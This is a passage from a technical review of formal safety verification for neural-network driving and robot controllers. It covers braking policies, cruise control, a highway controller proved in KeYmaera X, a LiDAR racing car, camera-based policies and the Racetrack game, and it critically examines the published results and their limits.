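| Cruise control (2021) | drives at 28 m/s forever | the gap reaches zero | unlimited |
| Highway car (2025) | brakes or accelerates at will, within limits | the cars overlap | unlimited |

### A learned brake

In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) study a policy that takes over braking once a car detects a stationary vehicle ahead. Its network, which has hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, takes the distance and speed as inputs and outputs a braking force 15 times a second. The team trained it in CARLA, a driving simulator, for 1,000 runs that began about 100 m from the obstacle at 25 to 28 m/s. The reward penalised stopping more than 5 m short and penalised collisions according to their impact.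 In one run, the trained policy stopped the car from 25.6 m/s in 8.5 seconds, 1.9 m from the obstacle.

The car's motion is linear in the gap, the speed and the acceleration, but the policy outputs a force, so a second network with 80 neurons converts force and speed into acceleration. The force depends on the speed, but older methods using boxes and ordinary polyhedra treat the two as independent, and within two steps their computed sets were too large to be useful. Star sets preserve the relation by describing both inputs with the same coefficients.

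An exact computation of 50 steps took 831 seconds for starting distances of 97 to 97.5 m and starting speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. A faster version, which encloses all the star sets in one box after each step, took 104 seconds and was almost as precise.

### A condition stricter than "no collision"

Tran and colleagues require that the time to collision, calculated from the current speed and acceleration, always exceed the time that full braking would need to stop the car. They do not check directly for a collision. They estimate the braking time as v/12.5 seconds, so the stopping distance is v²/25 metres. If the current braking is enough to stop the car short of the obstacle, the time to collision is infinite, so the program works with its inverse, which is then zero.

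At 25 m/s, for example, full braking stops the car in 2 seconds and 25 m, but a car that is not braking meets the condition only if it is more than 50 m away. A violation is therefore a warning, and the car may still be able to stop. If the condition holds, full braking would still prevent a collision, so the car is not in an inevitable collision state. This conclusion depends on a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than ordinary road cars can achieve.

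### From a verdict to a map

One run of the verifier gives "safe" or "uncertain" for one starting set. To find where safety ends, Tran and colleagues took nine bands of distances and began each with a range of speeds that passed. They raised the top speed in the range by a small increment and ran the verifier again, repeating until the result was "uncertain". The last top speed that passed is the boundary for that band, accurate to within one increment.

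| Distance to the obstacle (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Highest speed from which full braking would stop the car (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 35 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 35 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 35 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 35 |

The last column is calculated from the stopping distance at the near end of each band and capped at the study's speed limit of 35 m/s. Above those speeds, a crash at the near end is not the policy's fault. It is unknown whether the policy is safe at speeds between the two columns, because the search stops when a proof fails, even if it hasn't found a crash. It would also stop at the first unsafe speed even if some higher speeds were safe.

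This unknown region is large, running from 4 to nearly 16 m/s at distances of 10 to 20 m. No training run began that close to an obstacle, which may be part of the reason. But even at the distance where training runs began, the proof holds only up to 26 m/s, although training speeds went up to 28 m/s.

Random simulation can narrow such a region by finding starting positions that lead to failures. In a cruise-control test in the same paper, the team proved four networks safe when the car ahead started beyond the 90 to 100 m mark, depending on the network. Simulations produced failures only when it started at the 70 m mark or closer. In the 20 to 30 m between, neither method showed whether the networks were safe. The largest network had the widest unknown region.

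### What 3.3 seconds can prove

The proofs behind the map cover 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds. Tran and colleagues argue that a proof should cover at least the time full braking would take, which is 2.8 seconds at the highest speed. However, the policy brakes much more gently. The run described above lasted 128 steps, so a proof covering 50 steps would end well before the car stopped.

In three of the bands (30–40, 40–50 and 90–100 m), a car at the boundary speed could not reach the obstacle within 3.3 seconds even if it never braked, so a proof that it doesn't collide in that time would be worthless. The stricter condition partly fixes this, because it shows that full braking would still work at the end of the 3.3 seconds. There is still no proof that the policy then brakes hard enough.

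The map also assumes that the obstacle never moves and that the car measures the distance to it exactly. It therefore doesn't cover a vehicle that cuts in and then brakes, and a policy whose only inputs are the distance and the car's own speed cannot distinguish that vehicle from a stationary obstacle.

### Sets that close on themselves

A longer horizon would help, but a cruise controller has no natural moment at which to stop checking. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, remove the horizon altogether. Their program follows the starting set X₀ forwards through sets X₁, X₂ and so on, and stops with a proof when two things are true:

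- The newest set Xₖ lies entirely inside the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁.
- None of the sets touches the crash set.

Every state in the union then has its next state in the union too, so no run that starts there can leave it. The union is also a set of safe starting states, usually larger than the original set. Bacci and colleagues call this the first method for proving time-unbounded safety of neural networks that control dynamical systems. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 analysis of VerticalCAS had already ended the same way, when its set of reachable cells stopped changing, but it relied on a fixed division into cells.

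The approximation has to be tight enough to avoid the crash set and loose enough to close, meaning that no step leads out of it. These requirements conflict in cruise control because both cars keep driving and their positions never repeat.

A rectangle bounds each car's position separately, so it soon contains states in which the gap between the cars is zero, and the program raises a false alarm. An octagon also bounds the sum and difference of each pair of variables, so it preserves the gap. But it also bounds the absolute positions, which grow at every step, so a new octagon never fits inside the old ones and the program runs forever.

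Bacci and colleagues therefore chose by hand which quantities to bound: the gap, the difference in speed, the speed of the car ahead and the acceleration of the car behind. They did not bound position along the road. An optimiser finds the largest and smallest values each quantity can take after one more step. The calculation represents the network exactly, using an on/off variable for each neuron, and the program repeats it for each action the network might choose. The largest and smallest values found are the bounds of the next set of states.

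Because the sets limit how large the gap can get, the proofs show that the policy avoids a crash and also that it doesn't fall back indefinitely. A policy that always brakes would never hit the car ahead, but it would never produce a closed set either.

### The cruise-control result and its starting set

In the experiment, the car ahead drives at a constant 28 m/s. Every tenth of a second, the policy reads the gap and its own speed, then accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². Bacci and colleagues trained 22 such policies, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and gave the program 300 seconds to verify each one. The program proved 20 of them safe for all time. On average, the sets closed after 467 steps, or about 47 seconds of driving.

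The success rate is partly a result of selection. With the simpler of two rewards, a policy went on to verification only if it had survived every step of its 100-second test runs. The rate also fell sharply, to 5 of 22 policies, when the readings could be off by up to 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s. The other 17 may still be safe, although the paper describes the drop as a loss of safety. The program never establishes that a policy is unsafe, because it either stops at a possible false alarm or runs out of time.

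Bacci and colleagues fixed the starting set in advance, without giving a reason for the values, whereas Tran's team searched for the limits of theirs. The rear car starts between 0 and 10 m along the road at exactly 36 m/s, and the car ahead starts between 40 and 50 m. The gap is therefore 30 to 50 m, and it closes at 8 m/s.

The published numbers cannot all be right. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 8 seconds to lose the extra 8 m/s, and in that time it gains 32 m on the car ahead. From a gap of 30 m, every policy crashes within about 6 seconds. A sound method could not prove any policy safe from a starting set that contains this state, let alone 20. Either the experiment used other values or the proofs contain a mistake. The figure of 20 out of 22 is therefore in doubt, though the explanation of why the sets have to close does not depend on these numbers.

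Even with corrected numbers, the guarantee would cover a drive of any length, but only while the car ahead keeps to 28 m/s. It would no longer apply once that car slowed down.

### Repairing a policy when the proof fails

A failed proof contains information about where the problem started, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses this information to change the policy. Cruise control is again one of the tests. The policies take one fixed action in each cell of a grid, so a repair can change a few cells and leave the rest unchanged.

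Forbidding the last action before a crash often doesn't help, because the car may already be going too fast to stop. The program, ReachECO, first looks for a different action at the step where the sets include an unsafe state. If no action helps, it goes back a step and looks for one that can be followed safely for two steps. If that fails too, it goes back another step and requires three. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so the program has to find a combination that works for all of them. It then resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

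The proof for the repaired policy holds up to a fixed horizon or, if the sets close, for all time. The analysis also covers the motion between the policy's decisions, which Bacci's does not. The procedure always ends, but it may return "unknown". On the cruise-control test and two others, it repaired policies that had failed verification.

### A highway controller written by hand

The highway study drops the assumption that the car ahead is predictable. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) responds to a challenge set for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a simulated car among other traffic. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, the language in which the VerticalCAS envelope is expressed.

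They began with a controller that contains no network. The model has two cars of length L on a single straight lane. Neither reverses or exceeds the speed limit. The other car may choose any acceleration at any moment, up to a maximum braking rate B. The controlled car can count on a braking rate of only b, which may be lower than B, and it may take up to T seconds between decisions. With xₑ and vₑ for the position and speed of the controlled car, and xₒ and vₒ for those of the car ahead, the starting set requires

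xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B)

If both cars braked now, the controlled car would stop behind the other without touching it, even with its weakest brakes against the other's strongest. In any other state, a crash may be unavoidable. To choose an acceleration a that is not full braking, the car needs extra room for the time until its next decision. If it will still be moving at that point, the left side grows by

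(a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vₑT)

Suppose the cars are 5 m long, both brake at 5 m/s², and T is one second. The controlled car is travelling at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s. The distance between their front bumpers must exceed 55 m at the start. The controlled car must brake at distances up to 85 m. It may hold its speed from 85 m and accelerate at 5 m/s² from 120 m.

Another response to the challenge, *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta*, builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that the challenge document suggests. The model's safe distance is based on the car accelerating as hard as it can throughout its reaction time, which gives the same 120 m in this example. The rule from KeYmaera X is less restrictive because its distance depends on what the car is about to do.

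Prebet and colleagues proved that a car with this controller never collides with the car ahead, however long the trip. A second theorem covers the case in which the other car is behind and the controlled car avoids a collision by accelerating. Both proofs cover the motion between the controller's decisions.

### Letting a network take its place

The hand-written controller chooses an acceleration, but the network outputs three scores, for "brake", "hold speed" and "accelerate". Prebet and colleagues connected the two with a refinement proof. They wrote an intermediate controller that receives three arbitrary scores, selects the action with the highest score, and proceeds only if that action passes the original safety test. They then proved that the original controller could do anything the intermediate one can, so the original safety proof applies to the intermediate controller too.

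As with VerticalCAS, the remaining condition concerns only the network. In every state that satisfies the inequality above, the network may choose "hold speed" or "accelerate" only if there is enough room for that action. "Brake" is always allowed. The team used KeYmaera X to prove that this short condition is equivalent to the longer one the theory requires, then gave the short one to NCubeV, the verifier from the VerticalCAS study.

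The network also receives the positions and speeds of up to three cars further ahead, which the two-car model leaves out. For this check, the team also assumed that each of these cars is faster than the one behind it, so that the car directly ahead is not about to run into anything. The check therefore does not cover traffic jams, where the cars further ahead are slower.

### Both trained networks fail

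The theorems hold for the hand-written controller, but neither of the networks that the team trained met the condition.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions where the network takes a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them all | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes found in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

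The crashes come from simulations that started in the regions NCubeV had found. For the first network, braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. There are fewer crashes than regions because a forbidden action does not always lead to a crash.

Prebet and colleagues trace the first network's failure to its training. The simulator moves the other cars with a model developed to study congestion, in which drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn that they might. In 1,000 test runs from states where a crash was still avoidable, it crashed 99.6% of the time when the car ahead braked hard.

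For the second network, they made the training harsher. A car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision, and 80% of the runs began in states that satisfied the inequality. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier, and assumed that the controlled car's brakes always worked at full strength. The network then completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, but NCubeV still found thousands of starting points that led to one. A developer relying on tests would probably have accepted the network, although 1,000 clean runs show only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such runs end in a crash.

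The second network's higher crash counts do not mean that it is worse, because its check covered up to five cars instead of two and assumed different brakes.

### When the simulator and the model disagree

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 of the runs in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with hard braking, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop at once, which the theorem rules out. The simulator caused these crashes because it moves the cars in short jumps. With shorter jumps they disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

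A larger disagreement concerned the meaning of "brake". Under the written specification, braking always slows the car. In the policies supplied with the challenge, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is doing 10 m/s and the target is 20 m/s, "brake" sets the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. Prebet and colleagues followed the specification and trained their own networks, so their results do not apply to the supplied policies.

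The safety condition can also filter an unsafe network's actions while it drives. Prebet and colleagues tested this on the first network with a monitor, which replaces any forbidden action with braking, and with a shield, which chooses the permitted action with the highest score. With either one, the crash rate behind a hard-braking car fell from 99.6% to zero in 1,000 runs, and the average reward tripled.

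The theorem covers a shielded car only while the traffic behaves as modeled. A shield of this kind normally checks this condition too, and stops intervening when the traffic departs from the model. In this simulator, the check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the team relaxed it. They also had to widen its speed limits because the simulated cars sometimes exceeded them. The shield's clean record in this simulator is therefore a test result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

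## A racing car that steers by LiDAR, and policies that act on images

The policies in the earlier sections receive distances, speeds and angles, usually without error, but many real robots have only raw sensor readings. A proof about such a robot needs an observation model, a rule that gives the sensor's output for every state of the vehicle. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) presents an observation model for a small racing car with a laser scanner. The team proved most of their networks safe under this model, then tested the networks on the car. Networks with a complete proof still hit walls, because reflective surfaces made the scanner misread distances.

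### The car and the hallway

The car is a small model built for the F1/10 racing competition. Its LiDAR sends out laser beams in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. Ten times a second, a neural network turns these distances into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle never changes, so the car accelerates to about 2.4 m/s and then holds that speed.

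The track is a square of hallways with a right turn at each corner. The starting set is a range of positions 20 cm wide in the middle of a hallway. The horizon is seven seconds, long enough for the car to take one turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway. The crash set contains every position within 0.3 m of a wall. The model treats the car as a point with axles 22.5 cm in front and behind, so most of this margin covers the car's body.

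Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and a more stable successor, TD3. A network earned 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. It also lost points for sharp steering on the straights, because smooth policies are easier to verify.

### How the model computes a ray

In an empty hallway, geometry determines every reading. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the length of the ray is

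d / cos φ

The car's position determines the distance d, and its heading and the ray's fixed angle relative to the car determine the angle φ. If nothing is within 5 m, the reading is 5 m.

The formula is very sensitive to the car's heading for rays almost parallel to a wall. If the wall is 0.75 m away and the car turns by one degree, a ray that was perpendicular to the wall changes by about a tenth of a millimetre, while a ray at 80 degrees from the perpendicular grows from 4.32 to 4.79 m. A slight uncertainty about the heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty about the network's input.

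Near a turn, the rays can reach four walls, and each wall has its own version of the formula. Which version applies depends on whether the ray points to the left or right of each of the turn's two corners. The tool represents the car's position and heading as ranges instead of exact values, so the same ray may hit the near wall from some of these states and the far wall from others. The tool has to follow both possibilities as separate branches. If ten rays could each hit either of two walls, a single step can produce up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and each can branch again a tenth of a second later.

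### Twenty centimetres in forty pieces

The team used Verisig because they could not express the rules for the LiDAR rays in any of the other tools. Verisig accepts networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which is the solution of a simple differential equation. It rewrites the network as a system of differential equations, combines them with the car's equations, and passes the result to a reachability tool called Flow*.

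The team cut the starting range into 40 subsets of 0.5 cm and analysed each separately to limit the branching and over-approximation. If that failed, they tried 100 subsets of 0.2 cm, then 200 of 0.1 cm. They gave up on a network if the analysis of the smallest subsets had not finished after ten hours. They trained a dozen networks with 21 rays as input, and four more to find the limits of the method.

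| Training | Rays | Neurons in each of two layers | Networks proved safe | Width of subsets | Average time per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 21 | 64 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 or 0.5 cm | 1.1 to 1.6 h |
| DDPG | 21 | 128 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 4.5 to 4.7 h |
| TD3 | 21 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 to 2.4 h |
| TD3 | 21 | 128 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 3.8 to 6.4 h |
| TD3 | 41 | 64 | 1 of 1, apart from 2 of its 100 subsets | 0.2 cm | 3.3 h |
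| TD3 | 41 | 128 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| TD3 | 61 | 64 or 128 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

The longest of these proofs took about 19 days of processor time for seven seconds of driving, although the team's 80-core machine could work on many subsets at once. With such narrow subsets, the average number of branches stayed between 1.3 and 3. Analyzing the network took 5 to 20% of the time, and analyzing the car's motion and the LiDAR rays took the rest. A network's smoothness mattered more than its size. Verification succeeded for all three of the larger TD3 networks with the widest subsets, but failed for one of the smaller DDPG networks even with the narrowest.

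The limit of about 40 rays is far below the 1,081 in a full scan. Twenty-one rays are enough to follow an empty hallway, but they are 11.5 degrees apart, so an object 60 cm wide could fit between two of them at a distance of 3 m. A policy that has to avoid such objects needs more rays than Verisig could handle. Each object would also add surfaces for a ray to hit, which would create more branches.

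The proof covers one turn. Since all the turns are alike, one could try to show that the car always leaves a turn in a state from which the next turn is safe, much as Bacci and colleagues show that their sets of states lead back into themselves. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this approach but did not carry it out.

### What happened in the real hallway

The team then drove the car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. When the car stood still in a known position, more than 90% of the unreflected rays were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. Reflection was the larger problem, because when a beam bounces off a shiny surface and does not return, the scanner registers no obstacle.

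The team ran each of the 12 networks ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. Of the 120 runs in each condition, 109 were safe with the surfaces covered and 72 were safe in the unmodified hallway. The four networks in the next table all had complete proofs. The table's last column comes from simulations in which the team removed five random LiDAR rays around the turn.

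| Network | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified | Safe simulations with missing rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 24% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 51% |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 75% |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 83% |

The networks rank in nearly the same order in the simulations as in the real hallway, so missing rays probably explain most of the crashes. Some rays went missing even when the surfaces were covered, and the team attributes the crashes in those runs to missing rays too.

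Ivanov and colleagues write that, with the surfaces covered, the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance. If this means that verified networks did better than unverified ones, their runs do not show it. With the surfaces covered, the ten networks with a proof were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without a proof were safe in 19 of 20. The runs do support the claim that the model is fairly accurate when few rays are missing.

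Adding the faults to the model and repeating the proof would be hard, because there are 20,349 ways to lose five rays out of 21, and the pattern may change at every step. A proof would also need a policy that survives the faults, and the team could not train one. They had added ordinary measurement noise during training, but a lost ray is a much larger error, because it makes a wall 1 m away appear to be at least 5 m away.

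### When the input is an image

An image of a street has no formula like the one for a LiDAR ray, because each pixel depends on the shape, material and lighting of whatever is in view. But without a rule that links states to images, the verifier cannot compute what the policy will do.

The rule can be exact if the scene is artificial. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, studies a drone that flies by camera through scenes made of coloured triangles. The image stays the same as long as every corner of every triangle stays in the same pixel. The space therefore divides into regions within which the camera captures identical images, and the policy needs to run only once per region, as in Bak and Tran's grid cells. Bak and Tran's rounding altered the system, but a camera already rounds positions to pixels, so this proof applies to the original policy.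 However, the drone's camera always points in the same direction, and the basic method worked for scenes of around 100 triangles, far fewer than a realistic street would need.

More recent work replaces the camera with something simpler. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) assembles each image from cut-out objects that move with the state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) use a neural network trained to draw the image. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) leaves out the image and instead limits how wrong the vehicle's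 estimate of its own state may be.

| Work | What replaces the camera | What may vary in the proof | Does the guarantee hold for the real camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estornell and colleagues | cut-out objects that shift and rotate | the state | no, only for images assembled this way |
| Geng and colleagues | a network that draws one image per state | the state | no, only for the drawn images |
| Akinwande and colleagues | a network that draws an image from the state and the height of the sun | the state and the height of the sun | no, only for the drawn images |
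| Lin and colleagues | limits on the error of the state estimate | the state and the error | only while its errors stay within the limits |

### Images made of moving parts

Most tools for checking a network's robustness allow each pixel to change by a small amount, which describes movement poorly. If a black pole on a white background may tilt anywhere between 40 and 45 degrees, a pixel in the area it could cover can be fully black or fully white, while pixels far from the pole stay the same.

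Estornell and colleagues describe movement by dividing the scene into objects and giving each one a rule that turns the state into a rotation or a shift. For an arm with two links, the image of the second link rotates with its own joint and moves with the end of the first link. An existing method called DeepG then computes, for each object, lower and upper bounds on every pixel as linear functions of the movement. The program layers the objects over the background, with those in front hiding those behind. Finally, it passes the bounds through the policy and the dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state.

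They tested this on three standard control tasks, in which a policy balances a pole on a cart or controls a pendulum or a two-link arm. The largest images were 100 × 100 pixels in colour, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding one such image took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. The computed sets stayed informative for several steps but grew looser with time. For the arm, they were also looser with the larger images.

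The sets are sound if the scene consists of these objects and they move as the rules describe. Both conditions hold in a simulator that draws its images this way. A real camera also records shadows, blur and objects that nobody cut out, and the paper says that real-world use would need further guarantees. None of the tests included a crash set, so there is no collision-avoidance result yet.

### A network that draws what the camera would see

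A world model here is a network that generates the image a camera would record in a given state. Joining it to the policy produces one larger network that maps states to actions, so the closed-loop methods of the earlier sections apply. Earlier studies used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN also takes random numbers as input, which let it generate different images of the same state. These numbers have no physical meaning, so we cannot tell which lighting or weather conditions are covered by a proof over a range of them.

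Geng and colleagues remove the random numbers, so their model generates exactly one image for each state. The model needs to reproduce accurately only the parts of the scene that affect the policy's action. To find these parts, they cover small patches of an image and measure how much the action changes, then give more weight in training to the patches that change it most. They also penalise the model whenever its image leads the policy to a different action from the one the original image produces.

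One of their tests uses a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. The average error in the brake command, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.12 with a GAN to 0.03. The computed range for the safety margin, which measures how far the car is from violating the requirement, shrank from 1.8 m to 0.5 m on average. In this test, the paper's "real camera" is the simulator's camera, so the comparison does not involve photographs of a real road.

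The starting set for the braking car covers gaps of 6 to 8 m, speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s and a range of braking strengths. In 800 seconds, the program settled 44% of the set, and the best competing way of splitting it settled 39%. To meet the requirement, the car must not collide within two seconds and must be at most 3.5 m from the obstacle at the end. The requirement doesn't limit the car's speed at that moment, so a car still rolling forwards could satisfy it.

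In these tests, the image and the policy caused 67 to 78% of the over-approximation on average, and the dynamics caused the rest. For the racing car, by contrast, most of the computing time went to the car and its LiDAR rays rather than the policy.

When Geng and colleagues trained the world model against the policy, they found that giving the action penalty too much weight made the model fit the policy instead of the camera images. A developer who retrains the policy may therefore also need a new world model. Because the model produces only one image per state, the proof cannot cover changes in lighting.

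### Adding the sun

Akinwande and colleagues restore the variation in the images, but represent it by a physical quantity, the height of the sun. Their model generates an image from the state and the sun's height, which can be anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees. They train it only on the simulator's images and do not adjust it to the policy. The proof lets the sun's height change freely from one image to the next, 20 times a second, so it covers far more variation than occurs on any real day.

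Their main test is again a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle in CARLA. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, and another chooses the braking force from this estimate and the car's exact speed. The starting set contains all distances up to 60 m and all speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. The crash set contains every state with a distance of zero or less. The horizon is 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for every car to stop or crash, because the modelled car slows at 2.53 m/s² even without braking. Tran and colleagues' proofs covered only 3.3 seconds, so they could end before the car stopped.

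| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Cells unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, drawn by a GAN, earlier method by Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, drawn by the same GAN, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, drawn by the world model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues first simulate thousands of runs from each cell. If none crashes, they try to prove the cell safe. They follow the set of states reachable from the cell forwards part of the way, then work backwards from the crash set to show that those states cannot reach it in the time that remains. This backward step settled 4,216 of the 4,677 safe cells in colour. They had not yet analysed most of the unresolved cells, and estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

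According to the paper's summary, the method resolves over 80% of the colour problem. Much of that 80% is easy to resolve because many of the crashes are unavoidable. The car can brake at up to 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By these figures, roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain an inevitable collision state, so only about 200 of the cells with a crash count against this policy. Of the roughly 6,700 cells in which a crash is always avoidable, the method has proved about 70% safe.

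The colour test also uses a policy that is easier to verify but less accurate than the original. The original estimates distance with an attention network, which current tools can bound only loosely, so the team substituted a simpler network. The average error on new images was 0.17 m for the attention network and 0.38 m for the substitute. In a separate comparison with a budget of ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe with the substitute and 10 with the attention network.

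No theorem guarantees that the world model's images match the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues measure the difference on images not used in training, and their model is closer to the simulator than the GANs are, but a small average difference does not rule out a large one in a critical state. The simulator also differs from a real road. Habeeb and colleagues cite tests by Fremont and colleagues in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track, and 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. These figures are encouraging for testers, but since about 7% of the runs that were safe in simulation were not safe on the track, a proof of safety in simulation does not prove that the real car is safe.

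### Limiting the error instead of modelling the image

Lin and colleagues study a policy that estimates the vehicle's state from camera images and acts on the estimate. They assume that the estimate's error is bounded and takes the worst possible value at every moment, so the analysis doesn't depend on how the camera produces the error. They then use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the states from which some sequence of these bounded errors leads to a failure.

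In their first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from images, and a simple formula steers. The team measured the network's errors on test images from the flight simulator X-Plane and chose limits that contained a given share of them. If it starts on the centre line, the aircraft stays safe with limits that contain up to 99.68% of the errors, but it can leave the runway with limits that contain 99.7%. The team also changed two numbers in the steering formula and found versions that stay safe at 99.7%.

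The guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway holds only while every image's error is within the limits, so 99.68% is not the probability of staying on the runway. An error outside the limits may well occur in 20 seconds of video. A single large error would rarely push the aircraft off, though, because the proof allows for the worst error at every moment and real errors vary. The advantage of this approach is that a developer can measure a real camera's errors and compare them with the limits. It would not have helped the racing car much, since limits wide enough to include a lost LiDAR ray would cover almost any reading.

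The second test is closer to collision avoidance. A rover on the Moon drives among obstacles at 1 m/s in the dark. While its headlights are off, the possible error in its position grows by 10 cm a second in each direction, and the error in its heading by about one degree a second. The policy is a neural network that imitates a conventional planner. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the steering commands the network could give at each point of a grid, and the analysis allows any command within those bounds. The analysis took about 30 minutes for a five-second horizon, plus 20 seconds to compute the unsafe states.

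For comparison, the team ran 10,000 simulations of the planner with random errors from every point of the grid. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states, probably for the same reason that simulations with random gusts missed the failures of Teuber and colleagues' airship. In a simpler test with one obstacle, NNV's unsafe sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's, so NNV would have raised more false alarms.

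Turning on the headlights resets the rover's error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues therefore computed, for each state, how long the rover can safely drive in the dark, and had it switch on the lights just before that time runs out. In simulation, starting points that had previously led to collisions no longer did. The lights must come on slightly earlier with the neural network than with the planner, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands are loose.

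## Racetrack: crashes on a grid

Racetrack is a pencil-and-paper game that AI researchers use as a simplified model of driving. A vehicle moves over a map of square cells, some of which are walls and some goals. Its position and velocity are whole numbers. At each step the policy changes each of the two velocity components by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine possible actions. The vehicle then moves by its new velocity. If it touches a wall, it has crashed and the run ends.

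A vehicle in Racetrack needs room to stop, even though there is no camera or laser scanner to model and there are no differential equations to solve. Suppose it heads straight for a long wall at speed v. If it brakes at every step, it moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on, for a total of v(v − 1)/2. At speed 4 it needs 6 cells to stop, so it stops in time if the wall is 7 cells away but is in an inevitable collision state if the wall is 6 cells away.

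### Few states, many runs

If the policy's actions always take effect, each starting state leads to exactly one run, so a policy can be verified on a finite map by trying every starting state. But researchers usually add noise, for example by making actions sometimes fail so that the vehicle keeps its old velocity, as if on a slippery road. Each step then has two possible outcomes, and 50 steps can produce 2⁵⁰ runs, more than a quadrillion, from a single starting state.

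*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason why enumeration is intractable. The argument applies to enumerating runs but not states, because two runs that reach the same position with the same velocity have the same possible futures. A program that records the states it has visited therefore needs to examine each one only once. The smallest map in the study is 12 cells by 35 and has 233 possible starting cells. Even counting every velocity that fits on the map, it has only about 370,000 states, and a computer can quickly run a small network on all of them.

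This shortcut fails when the state has more parts. Two vehicles on the same small map would have about 137 billion joint states. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, tried plain enumeration on several planning problems. It took less than a second per policy on a noise-free Racetrack but ran out of memory on every other problem. One of these, in which a truck delivers packages, has over 11.7 million starting states. Methods that handle many states at once are designed for problems of that size, and Racetrack is useful mainly as a small test for them.

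### Alternating between the program and the network

Christakis and colleagues verify a program instead of a set of equations. About 400 lines of C code move the vehicle, look up walls on the map, and call a neural network to choose each action. The network has 14 inputs, which describe the vehicle's position, velocity, and distances to walls and goals. It has 64 neurons in each hidden layer and one output for each of the nine actions.

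Christakis and colleagues connect a tool that analyses the program to one that analyses the network. Without this connection, the first tool would have to cover every action the network might return, and the second every input the network might receive. Both use abstract interpretation, which runs a computation on over-approximated sets of values instead of single values. For each step of the vehicle, the analysis works as follows.

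1. The program analyser, Crab, has a set of positions and velocities that the vehicle might have at this point. It works out from them which inputs the network could receive.
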